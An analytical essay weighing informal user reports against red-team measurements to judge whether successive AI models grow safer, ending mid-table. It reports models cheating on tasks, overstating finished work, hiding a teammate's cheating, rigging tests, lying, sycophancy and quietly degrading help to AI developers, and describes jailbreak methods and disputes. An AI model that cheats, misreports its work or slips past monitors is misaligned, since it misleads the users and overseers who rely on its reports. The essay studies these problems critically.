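# Informal user testing as evidence that AI models get safer with each generation

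## The forecast and the quantities it depends on

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, release new versions several times a year. Soon after each release, customers, hobbyists who enjoy getting a model to misbehave, and researchers in their spare time try the new version. They often report that it is harder to misuse than the last one, or better behaved, and some predict that later versions will be safer still. This testing is informal. Testers form an impression of the model without deciding in advance which requests to send, how many to send or what counts as a bad answer.

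Written out, the reasoning from impression to prediction runs like this:

1. A user tries version N of a model and forms a view of how safe it is.
2. The same user tries version N+1 and finds it safer.
3. So N+1 is safer than N.
4. So the developer's models are getting safer in the sense that matters.
5. So version N+2 will be safer again.

Step 3 follows only if the user's impression is accurate. The user may have sent a dozen requests to each version, months apart, and be comparing today's replies with a memory. Step 4 assumes that the user noticed the relevant kind of safety. Someone who finds that a chatbot no longer produces insults has learned almost nothing about whether it would help with a pathogen. Step 5 assumes that whatever caused the change will continue. If the developer hired a team to block one category of request, the next version will be safer only if the company keeps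 paying that team and attackers don't catch up.

Adding more users helps with some of these problems. If a thousand people agree that N+1 is safer, bad luck and bad memory are unlikely explanations. But if they all pasted in the same well-known prompts, we can't tell from their agreement whether those prompts test the right thing or what caused the change.

### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

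Safeguards are the measures developers take to stop their models from helping anyone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has been testing advanced AI systems since November 2023, lists the usual ones in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests and run monitoring systems that catch harmful output before the user sees it, and some try to detect and ban malicious users.

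A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to block. Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. One may yield a single offensive paragraph and never work again, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model, so a person with a long and dangerous project can use it throughout. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the scope is and how easy the method is to deploy, none of which can be judged from a post that says only "I broke it".

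Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in order to measure or fix its weaknesses. To quantify the results, red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated scoring rule. A person or a judge model (a language model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful) may apply the rule.

The measured success rate of harmful requests depends on how many times each request is tried, an effect that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work through in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, that chance is 98%. Two people testing the same model could therefore truthfully report different results, one that the model gave way once in a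 hundred tries and the other that nearly every request eventually succeeded. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which one method had 392 replies to choose from for each request and the other had one. Their published success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively.

Judges also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

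Chouldechova and colleagues propose comparing two attack success rates only after settling what counts as success, which harmful goals are in play and what resources the attacker has. An informal tester who prefers N+1 to N is in effect comparing two such rates without settling any of this. Chouldechova and colleagues do accept red-teaming as an existence proof, since one working jailbreak shows that a weakness exists, however casually the tester found it. A casual search that finds no jailbreak is much weaker evidence that the model has no weakness.

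### Why the sources disagree

Reading more reports does not settle the matter, because their findings often conflict. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described this problem in December 2025, after his team had spent two years looking for jailbreaks, often in cooperation with the companies whose models it attacked. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) listed the places where an outsider might look: system cards (the test reports that developers publish alongside a model), academic work, and Twitter posts by people announcing that they got a model to say something harmful. He said many of the findings "sort of point in different directions". Breaking a model looks very easy on Twitter, he said, but hard in some company papers, and about academic work he said "who knows".

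According to Davies, the accounts differ because robustness, meaning how well safeguards hold when someone is trying to defeat them, varies with the subject of the request, the company and the kind of access the attacker has. On one model, his team needed about five hours to defeat the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to defeat those on other harmful topics. A system card can therefore correctly report strong protection against bioweapons requests while users post genuine screenshots of toxic output from the same model. The institute's own trends report says progress over time can also look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. Companies still differed widely in mid-2026, when the research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that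 the safeguards on two held while those on the other two could be broken for under $300 each.

Public posts are also a skewed sample of the jailbreaks that exist. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, publishing a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because others could use it before the developer patches the model. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of the most dangerous kinds, but researchers who join those programmes sign confidentiality agreements. The jailbreaks that people post publicly therefore presumably tend to be milder.

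### Four things "safer" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safer." Its plainest sense is that a model more often refuses harmful requests made without any trick. Anyone can test this in a minute, but the result is easy to overrate because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index from an independent testing firm that addresses this by combining refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless requests on the same subjects. Test designers can also misjudge which requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permissible. A new version that refused all ten would look safer on that test, but it would mostly be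 more cautious.

A model can also get better at resisting known attacks. Many public jailbreaks are static attacks, which are fixed prompts or templates that do not change in response to the model. Developers can read these too and train against them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model complied with none of an outside partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, whether the partner asked plainly or used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

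Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the model's replies, are harder to resist, and serious adversaries work this way. According to the Fable 5 announcement, participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window. So experts may be able to jailbreak a product that had a perfect score against public techniques.

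The forecast also depends on how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can cheat or deceive without prompting from a malicious user, and a tester who counts refusals would never see this. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models the UK institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

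It would be a mistake to treat these quantities as unrelated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that specialises in red-teaming, gives each model separate scores for resisting jailbreaks and for conduct on ordinary tasks. Three models from November 2026 come out in the same order on both:

| Model | Chemical weapons: chance of a break per attempt | Ordinary tasks: share of runs with cheating |
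|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 8.0% |

A developer that is careful about one may also be careful about the other. Three models from two companies are weak evidence for that, and even among these the ratios differ. Neon's rate is about four times Astra's in the first column and ten times in the second.

Nothing forces the quantities to move together from one version to the next. Take an invented pair of models, Heron 1 and Heron 2:

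| | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests it refuses | 90% | 99% |
| Known jailbreaks that work on it | 30% | 4% |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Ordinary tasks on which it cheats | 3% | 9% |

Suppose the developer trained Heron 2 on every public collection of jailbreaks, which accounts for the top two rows. Heron 2 is also more capable and can read obscure encodings that the old monitoring system cannot, so an expert can use them to get requests past the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute gives this as one way a more capable system can be easier to attack. Suppose also that heavier training on finishing long tasks taught Heron 2 to take shortcuts.

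A hobbyist with ten saved jailbreaks will see about three of them work on Heron 1 and, most likely, none on Heron 2. If the hobbyist then reports that Heron 2 is "much safer", the report is honest and accurate for the jailbreaks tried. It is wrong about safety against an expert attacker, and wrong for a business that leaves the model running unsupervised overnight with access to the company's accounts.

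*AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. Leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide outright or to reinforce delusions. Yet most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress was apparent. The models had improved on one measure and were still weak on another, which falls short of the reversal in the Heron example. A developer may also rate the overall risk from newer models as higher. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, successors to the June models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations,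 so the new rating reflects lower confidence rather than a measured decline in behaviour.

### The model and the product around it

Somebody typing into a chat window is testing a product, and the model is only one part of it. The product also includes classifiers (separate AI systems that flag risky requests or replies), a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the conversation), and account rules that determine who may use which features. The company can change any of these without changing the model.

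Claude Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions, with verification programmes for organisations applying to use Mythos.

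At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share must have been far higher for people testing the model's limits, since they send the kind of requests the classifiers are meant to detect. A tester who asked Fable 5 about pathogens and was impressed by its caution may have been reading replies from Opus 4.8.

System prompts matter in a similar way. The system card for the June models mentions room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training for later releases. Software developers who connect to the model directly write their own system prompts, so they would have used the model without that update. Chouldechova and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the configuration under test. On that view, a claude.ai user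 and a developer with a direct connection have tested two different systems, which is enough to explain a disagreement between them.

The surrounding layers offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the user can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the trained refusals. For its index, Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would encounter each in that form. This choice is sensible, but it means that closed models' scores include protections that open-weight models' scores leave out.

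Developers can also loosen the safeguards around a model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier applies, after users complained that Fable 5 was blocking harmless questions. The change cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85%, while dual-use work such as virology stayed blocked. A user who put everyday biology questions to Fable 5 in June and again in late August would have found it far more forthcoming the second time, although its name had not changed. Anyone who had used its strictness in June to predict the direction of Claude models would have been extrapolating from a setting that Anthropic had always meant to relax.

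## What users and hobbyists report about successive versions

Some of the people who say that models behave better with each generation are AI safety researchers, and two of the best known work for companies that build the models. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. By "aligned" he means, roughly, that a model follows the intent behind its instructions and its company's policies, without looking for loopholes or overstating its certainty. When readers objected that he could count only the misalignment somebody had detected, he replied that the trend appears in real-world use as well as in formal evaluations.

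Barak wrote that the improvement has not been enough for the higher stakes that come with more capable models. He listed dishonesty, cheating for reward and vulnerability to attack among the problems that nobody has fully solved.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, mentions users more briefly in *Alignment is not solved*. He relies mainly on automated audits, which showed models improving during 2025, and adds that anecdotes and user impressions agree with them. He does not describe the users or their tasks, so their impressions can support the audits a little but could not replace them.

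Leike also recalls that early in 2025 he was worried enough about where models were heading to write an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He says the memo has not held up well. Anyone extrapolating from those models would have predicted worse behaviour, and by Leike's measures that prediction would have been wrong within the year.

Both men's employers have an interest in the answer, but insiders also see things that customers can't. Leike mentions that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception in tests, and that Anthropic removed most of the problem before release. Customers who compared Opus 4 with its predecessor saw only the repaired version. They could learn something about the product from using it, but very little about how hard it was for Anthropic to fix, which matters if the next model needs more repair.

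A bolder argument from personal experience circulated among alignment researchers in late 2025. Its proponents found models kind, a little naive, and better at following their developers' intentions with each release, even as companies trained them harder and harder with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. There had long been a worry that training an AI system hard on a proxy for what people want would teach it to value the proxy. In the proponents' experience, models still sometimes cheat for reward, but less than expected, and they admit it when asked.

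The optimists also find it hard to make a model dishonest just by prompting it. They argue that the well-known demonstrations give the model good reason to infer that its user wants it to lie. One of these puts an AI trader in a struggling firm, where colleagues talk about how much depends on it just after one of them has passed on inside information. In related experiments, clear instructions brought the rate of misconduct close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether they opposed or favoured it. The optimists interpret this behaviour as an attempt to infer what the user wants. They also expect jailbreaks to fade, because jailbreaks confuse a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and a smarter model should be harder to confuse.

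That last step is a prediction from a theory of why jailbreaks work. Years of friendly conversations with chatbots provide almost no evidence for it, because friendly users aren't trying to confuse the model.

### A contrary report from harder tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a very different experience. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, posted in April 2026, he described working with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long projects he left them to do alone. They oversold their work, played down problems, and declared jobs finished that plainly weren't.

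Greenblatt once had a model set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model told him the job was done. Another time, he had several AI agents work separately on raising the same score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had a good score because of blatant cheating. The model didn't flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning a mixture that included that approach.

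In both cases, the model told Greenblatt what had gone wrong as soon as he asked. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The optimists report the same behaviour and count it in the models' favour, which is partly fair. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, and those who suspect nothing come away with a good impression of the model even though their machines are broken.

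Greenblatt thinks models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where the work is hard to check. If he is right, users could honestly report improvement with every version while the gap between appearance and quality widened, and those who checked the work least would be the most enthusiastic.

He also compared the two versions, more cautiously than most people do. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5. He attributed most of this to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, which had grown from 200,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million. Opus 4.6 still tended to stop early, but typically after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so he ran into the problem less often. But he saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6, which cheated well over half the time on some kinds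 of task.

Greenblatt doesn't conclude that Opus 4.6 was the more dishonest model. At about the time it came out, he had begun giving models very hard tasks with no program to grade the results, and such tasks seem to invite cheating. This change in his work might account for much of the difference.

Other users face the same difficulty, because people give harder work to better models. As an invented example, suppose each version cheats on 20% of tasks at the limit of its ability and 2% of tasks well within it. The old version's limit is a job that would take a person four hours, and the new version's is a sixteen-hour job. A user who keeps assigning four-hour jobs sees cheating fall from 20% to 2%, while one who moves up to sixteen-hour jobs sees no change. Both reports are accurate, but the model's tendency to cheat at the limit of its ability hasn't changed.

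Which user's measure is better depends on the question. A company that will keep giving its AI system the same modest jobs should care about the first number. The second seems more relevant to a forecast about safety, since the worry is what models will do when people trust them with the hardest work they can manage. Greenblatt raises this point against Anthropic's own assessments too. A fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, so he was sceptical when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which he had not used, as its best-aligned model so far. He guessed that it was somewhat better than Opus 4.6 on the problems he cared about, but not hugely so.

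Greenblatt's forecast is more hopeful than his title suggests. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviours he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6. He expected them to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about whether the work is good. He and the optimists therefore disagree more about how widely the improvement will extend than about the direction of change.

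### Why careful users disagree

Greenblatt says that his use of AI is unusual. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming and reads each change as it appears should see fewer of these problems. Much of the work inside AI companies is like this, and Greenblatt thinks their employees are especially likely to believe that current models are well aligned. He suspects that his unusual use explains part of the gap between his experience and Anthropic's published descriptions. He attributes another part to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measurements, and allows that commercial bias may also contribute.

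Some company employees accepted much of Greenblatt's account. One replied that it had persuaded him the behaviours were more common than he had thought, because Greenblatt's way of working brings them out more reliably than most. He still considered current models fairly well aligned. A few years earlier he had thought models this capable might plausibly scheme against their overseers or pursue malign goals across many conversations, and he saw no sign of either. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it less encouraging. By then the two men hardly disagreed about how the models behave, but the employee was comparing them with what he had feared, while Greenblatt was comparing them with an honest colleague.

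People also disagree about what to call the same output. When the optimistic argument appeared in late 2025, one reader answered that models lied to him every day, inventing quotations and disabling software tests so that a problem would seem solved. Another said they hardly ever lied to him. He chose questions the models could probably answer truthfully, and he didn't call a false statement a lie unless the speaker knew it was false. A third asked how much of the difference came from using coding agents instead of a chat window. The argument then turned to one conversation in which ChatGPT had supplied made-up quotations from a PDF, but in most such disagreements the two sides never have a transcript they can both read.

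Users' growing skill distorts their comparisons between versions. An experienced user learns which questions produce nonsense and stops asking them, so the model appears to improve even if nobody has changed it. A user who has learned where to look for cheating will find more of it in the next version, even if that version cheats no more often.

Some complaints concern manners more than safety. One Claude user finds that newer versions describe their work in invented jargon, and he got a condescending correction when he asked a simple question about resistors. He guesses that training on longer tasks makes a model less agreeable, much as spending too long alone can make a person less agreeable. A polite model can still cheat, but many users mean something like agreeableness when they say a model is "better behaved", and reports on that are also mixed.

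### What ordinary use cannot reveal

Someone replied to Barak's appeal to real-world use that ordinary use could fail to reveal misalignment even if it were there. He guessed that current models had drives that would lead to bad outcomes if the models could plan further ahead. He called this guess very speculative and said only that nobody should be more than 90% confident of the opposite.

The logic is easy to state in terms of odds. Good reports should change someone's mind according to this rule:

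odds after the reports = odds before × (chance of such reports if the model is sound ÷ chance of such reports if it has a hidden flaw)

If a flaw would appear only in conditions that ordinary users never create, such as when a model controls a company's own safety research, good reports are equally likely whether or not the model has the flaw. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a million good reports do not change the odds that the flaw exists.

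If hidden misalignment occasionally shows in a model's behaviour, a large public is likely to encounter it. A model that behaves alarmingly in one conversation in 100,000 will do so about ten times in a million. The argument therefore depends on whether hidden misalignment would show at all, and whether users would recognise it. Barak thinks monitoring and evaluations are imperfect but useful enough to keep the gap between observed and actual alignment within bounds. Other optimists add that models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that this reasoning has been broadly honest. They think a model that can't hide a plan in its written reasoning is probably not hiding one from users.

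Another critic of Barak's post pointed out that companies train against whatever misbehaviour they can see, so visible misbehaviour should decline over the years whether or not the training reaches the underlying cause. This seems to me the more serious problem for a forecast, because even perfectly accurate user reports should show steady improvement in either case. Barak concedes part of the point, writing that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, since they are already quite aware of their situation.

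The objection is much weaker against complaints like Greenblatt's, because people can check whether a script ran without a theory of hidden motives. Bad work of that kind goes undetected mostly because people don't check.

### Hobbyist jailbreakers and Claude Fable 5

Hobbyists who try to break models test them in ways that ordinary users don't, and most of what they report is minor. The day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, one of them noticed that prompts he had used to obtain copyrighted song lyrics no longer worked. He concluded that Anthropic was monitoring his activity, and credited the company with trying harder than its rivals. His observation is useful, but he was guessing at the cause, since Anthropic could have trained the new model differently or added a filter that applied to everyone.

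Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking successive models, gets far more attention. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June 2026, and within days Pliny announced on X that it had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The public evidence consisted of screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as the model's system prompt.

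Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained general information already available to the public. The first claim is plausible, since an older model takes over when a classifier flags a request, but a reader can't tell from screenshots which model responded. Screenshots also leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how often the method worked.

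The two sides also meant different things by "jailbreak". For Anthropic, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards, including the separate classifiers, and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Talking a model out of its refusals doesn't meet that standard, and the company called it a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. Pliny may well have succeeded under a looser definition that counts any help the safeguards are meant to block. The stricter definition is convenient for Anthropic, but it also matches the harm that most people worry about. When Anthropic presented a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, it acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe their severity.

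*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, omits these distinctions and reports only that Fable 5's restriction on creating cyberattacks was bypassed within days. Someone collecting reports from the web could easily count Pliny's announcement and this post as two findings, when the post only repeats the announcement.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, named Pliny's viral jailbreak as the immediate cause. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a narrower technique that had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic said that other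 public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. The two accounts may not concern the same jailbreak.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked the technique behind the government's order in over 99% of cases. Anyone who retried the technique in July and noticed the improvement would have learned only that Anthropic had fixed one widely discussed problem.

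Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could deliberately give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after criticism it decided to make the restriction visible. Until then, a tester in that area could have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

Anthropic's statement maintains that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also predicts that someone eventually will. Put beside the other early results for Fable 5, the claims look less contradictory than the headlines did:

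| Who tested Fable 5 | What they were looking for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside partner of Anthropic | Compliance with single-message cyberattack requests, plain or using 30 public techniques | None |
| Participants in a bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | A universal jailbreak | None |
| 0DIN | Any working jailbreak | At least 11 |
| Pliny | Information on sensitive subjects | Screenshots, disputed by Anthropic |

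The first three results can all be correct, because an attack that works on a few requests is not universal, and 30 public techniques are a small part of what attackers have. The fourth result depends on which model wrote the answers and how useful an answer must be to count as help.

### Comparing versions by effort

Few hobbyists report how hard they had to work on each version, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. Pliny's general account gives no sign of progress. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, Pliny said that no company had yet built a model Pliny couldn't crack, and that old techniques, or slight variations on them, quickly defeat new models. But "cracked" is a yes-or-no result, so an attacker who always succeeds eventually will report the same outcome whether it took ten minutes or a week.

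Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute also broke every model it tried, but it recorded how long each one took. One model took about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. If Davies had reported only that the models were broken, his record would have looked just like Pliny's.

0DIN counted working jailbreaks across three Anthropic models and found 130 in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. These counts are much better evidence of a trend than a string of announcements, but the suspension in June cut the testing short, so 0DIN calls 11 a minimum and expects the true figure to be higher. The comparison also assumes equal effort on each model. Even if most of the drop from 91 to 11 holds up under further testing, Fable 5 also had heavy new classifiers around it, and a forecaster would want to know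 how much of the drop they caused.

The best attackers' results depend on skill, which makes them hard to repeat and to compare across models. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 podcast interview, Pliny and a collaborator, John V, described jailbreaking as almost entirely a matter of intuition and forming a bond with the model. Intuition improves with practice. If Pliny improves about as fast as safeguards do, every new model will seem about as easy to jailbreak as the last, even though a newcomer would find it much harder. Newcomers' experience matters as well, because they include most users and many would-be criminals.

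Who takes part similarly affects the companies' own results. Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty, complaining of interface bugs, faulty judging and changing criteria for success, and demanding that the company open the data to everyone. A bounty that ends without a winner shows only that the people who accepted its terms failed to break the model. Some of the strongest attackers may never have tried, and they may post successful attacks on X a few days after the launch.

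## Cases where user impressions could be checked

User impressions could be checked in a few disputes about whether a model had changed, because a company later searched its own systems for a fault or researchers still had access to the old version. In these cases, users were fairly good at detecting sudden faults. They were worse at identifying the cause, and they seem to be poor at measuring slow change.

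### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started withdrawing the update on Monday.

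OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company studies their ratings and habits. OpenAI also has in-house experts spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they talked about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have measured what they noticed. The company launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it.

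So the experts' unease was justified, and the users' approval misled the company. User approval probably also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Anyone who judged the update by how many people preferred it would have counted some of the sycophancy as an improvement.

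Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests and the A/B trial overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI came close to agreeing, and promised to block future launches over such signals even when the A/B results look good. That is probably wise, but one correct hunch is little evidence of how often hunches are correct. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't mention how testers felt about the others. If they feel uneasy about every new model, their unease in April was not evidence of a problem.

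### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of poor work by Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic later found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder, some requests had gone to the wrong servers, and some replies contained odd characters or broken code. The company's internal checks had missed the bugs at first, and its engineers identified them only after many reports from users.

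The bugs were small and overlapping, which helps explain the delay. One ran from 5 August to 4 September, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and got worse in its last week. A second ran from 26 August to 5 September and also affected a smaller model. On 12 September, Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

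Users had less evidence for their explanations of the decline than for the decline itself. Some accused Anthropic of making its models worse on purpose. The company answered that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone were to blame. Outsiders cannot verify the first claim, but the bugs do account for the symptoms.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, similarly traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March it tried to save users time by clearing old reasoning from any session left idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning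 behind what it was doing. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, and the code got worse.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, had not changed. People who said that Claude had got dumber had noticed a real decline in their work but mistakenly blamed the model. Developers who connected to the model directly did not have this problem.

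Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first couldn't easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its own staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the faults. Many staff were running a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. The instruction about short replies had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible, but few informal reports about a model's safety are that specific.

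The episode also shows how easily a fault in the product can spoil a comparison between generations. Anthropic introduced the instruction about short replies alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and removed it four days later. A programmer who compared Opus 4.7 on 17 April with Opus 4.6 as it had been in February was comparing a new model impaired by the instruction with an old one that was working normally. A colleague who remembered Opus 4.6 from the first week of April may have been remembering a model that kept losing its own reasoning. The two could easily have disagreed about whether the new generation was better, with no way of knowing why.

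Complaints of this kind are sometimes false alarms. Users of Claude 3 said in 2024 that it had declined since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment Willison preserved, that every server was loading the same unchanged model file and running the same software with the same randomness setting. He was probably right, though the 2025 bugs showed that an unchanged model can still give worse answers. Companies write long postmortems when they find a fault but at most a short denial when they find nothing, so a list of confirmed cases like this one makes users look more reliable than they are.

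### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known dispute of this sort dates from the first half of 2023, when many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. A popular rumour held that OpenAI was saving on computing costs. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI still offered both to developers. The first draft reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that would run. Many readers took this as proof that they had been right.

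Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, thought those readers had misunderstood the results. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither was really checking for divisors, but because the original test included only primes, the change in the usual guess looked like a severe loss of ability. The code result had a similar flaw. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as they stood, and the study had not checked whether the programs inside were correct.

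Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that the developer never repeats. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly, changes its behavior. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed and that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability.

A revised version of the study added 500 composite numbers and also scored the code with the formatting removed. Scored that way, GPT-4's code improved from 52% correct in March to 70% in June. Its accuracy on primes still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version answered without reasoning step by step as instructed. But the 84% probably overstates the March version's ability, because most of the added questions were easy. About 95% of the composites in the range have a factor below 30, and Narayanan and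 Kapoor had left such numbers out.

The enthusiasts had therefore noticed a real change. A prompt that worked in March could fail in June, and to a user whose routine has just broken, a change in the model's behavior feels much like a lost ability. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI conceded performance might have got worse on some tasks while most measures improved. But the popular conclusion that GPT-4 was becoming less intelligent went well beyond the evidence, as did the explanation about saving money.

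### One PDF and several settings

A smaller example comes from the late-2025 argument over whether models lie. A user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned PDF. The user said that nearly all of them were made up, and that asking for genuine ones produced more made-up quotations. The user shared the conversation, and, unusually, other people tried to reproduce the problem by finding the file and making the same request.

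| Who tried it | ChatGPT setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
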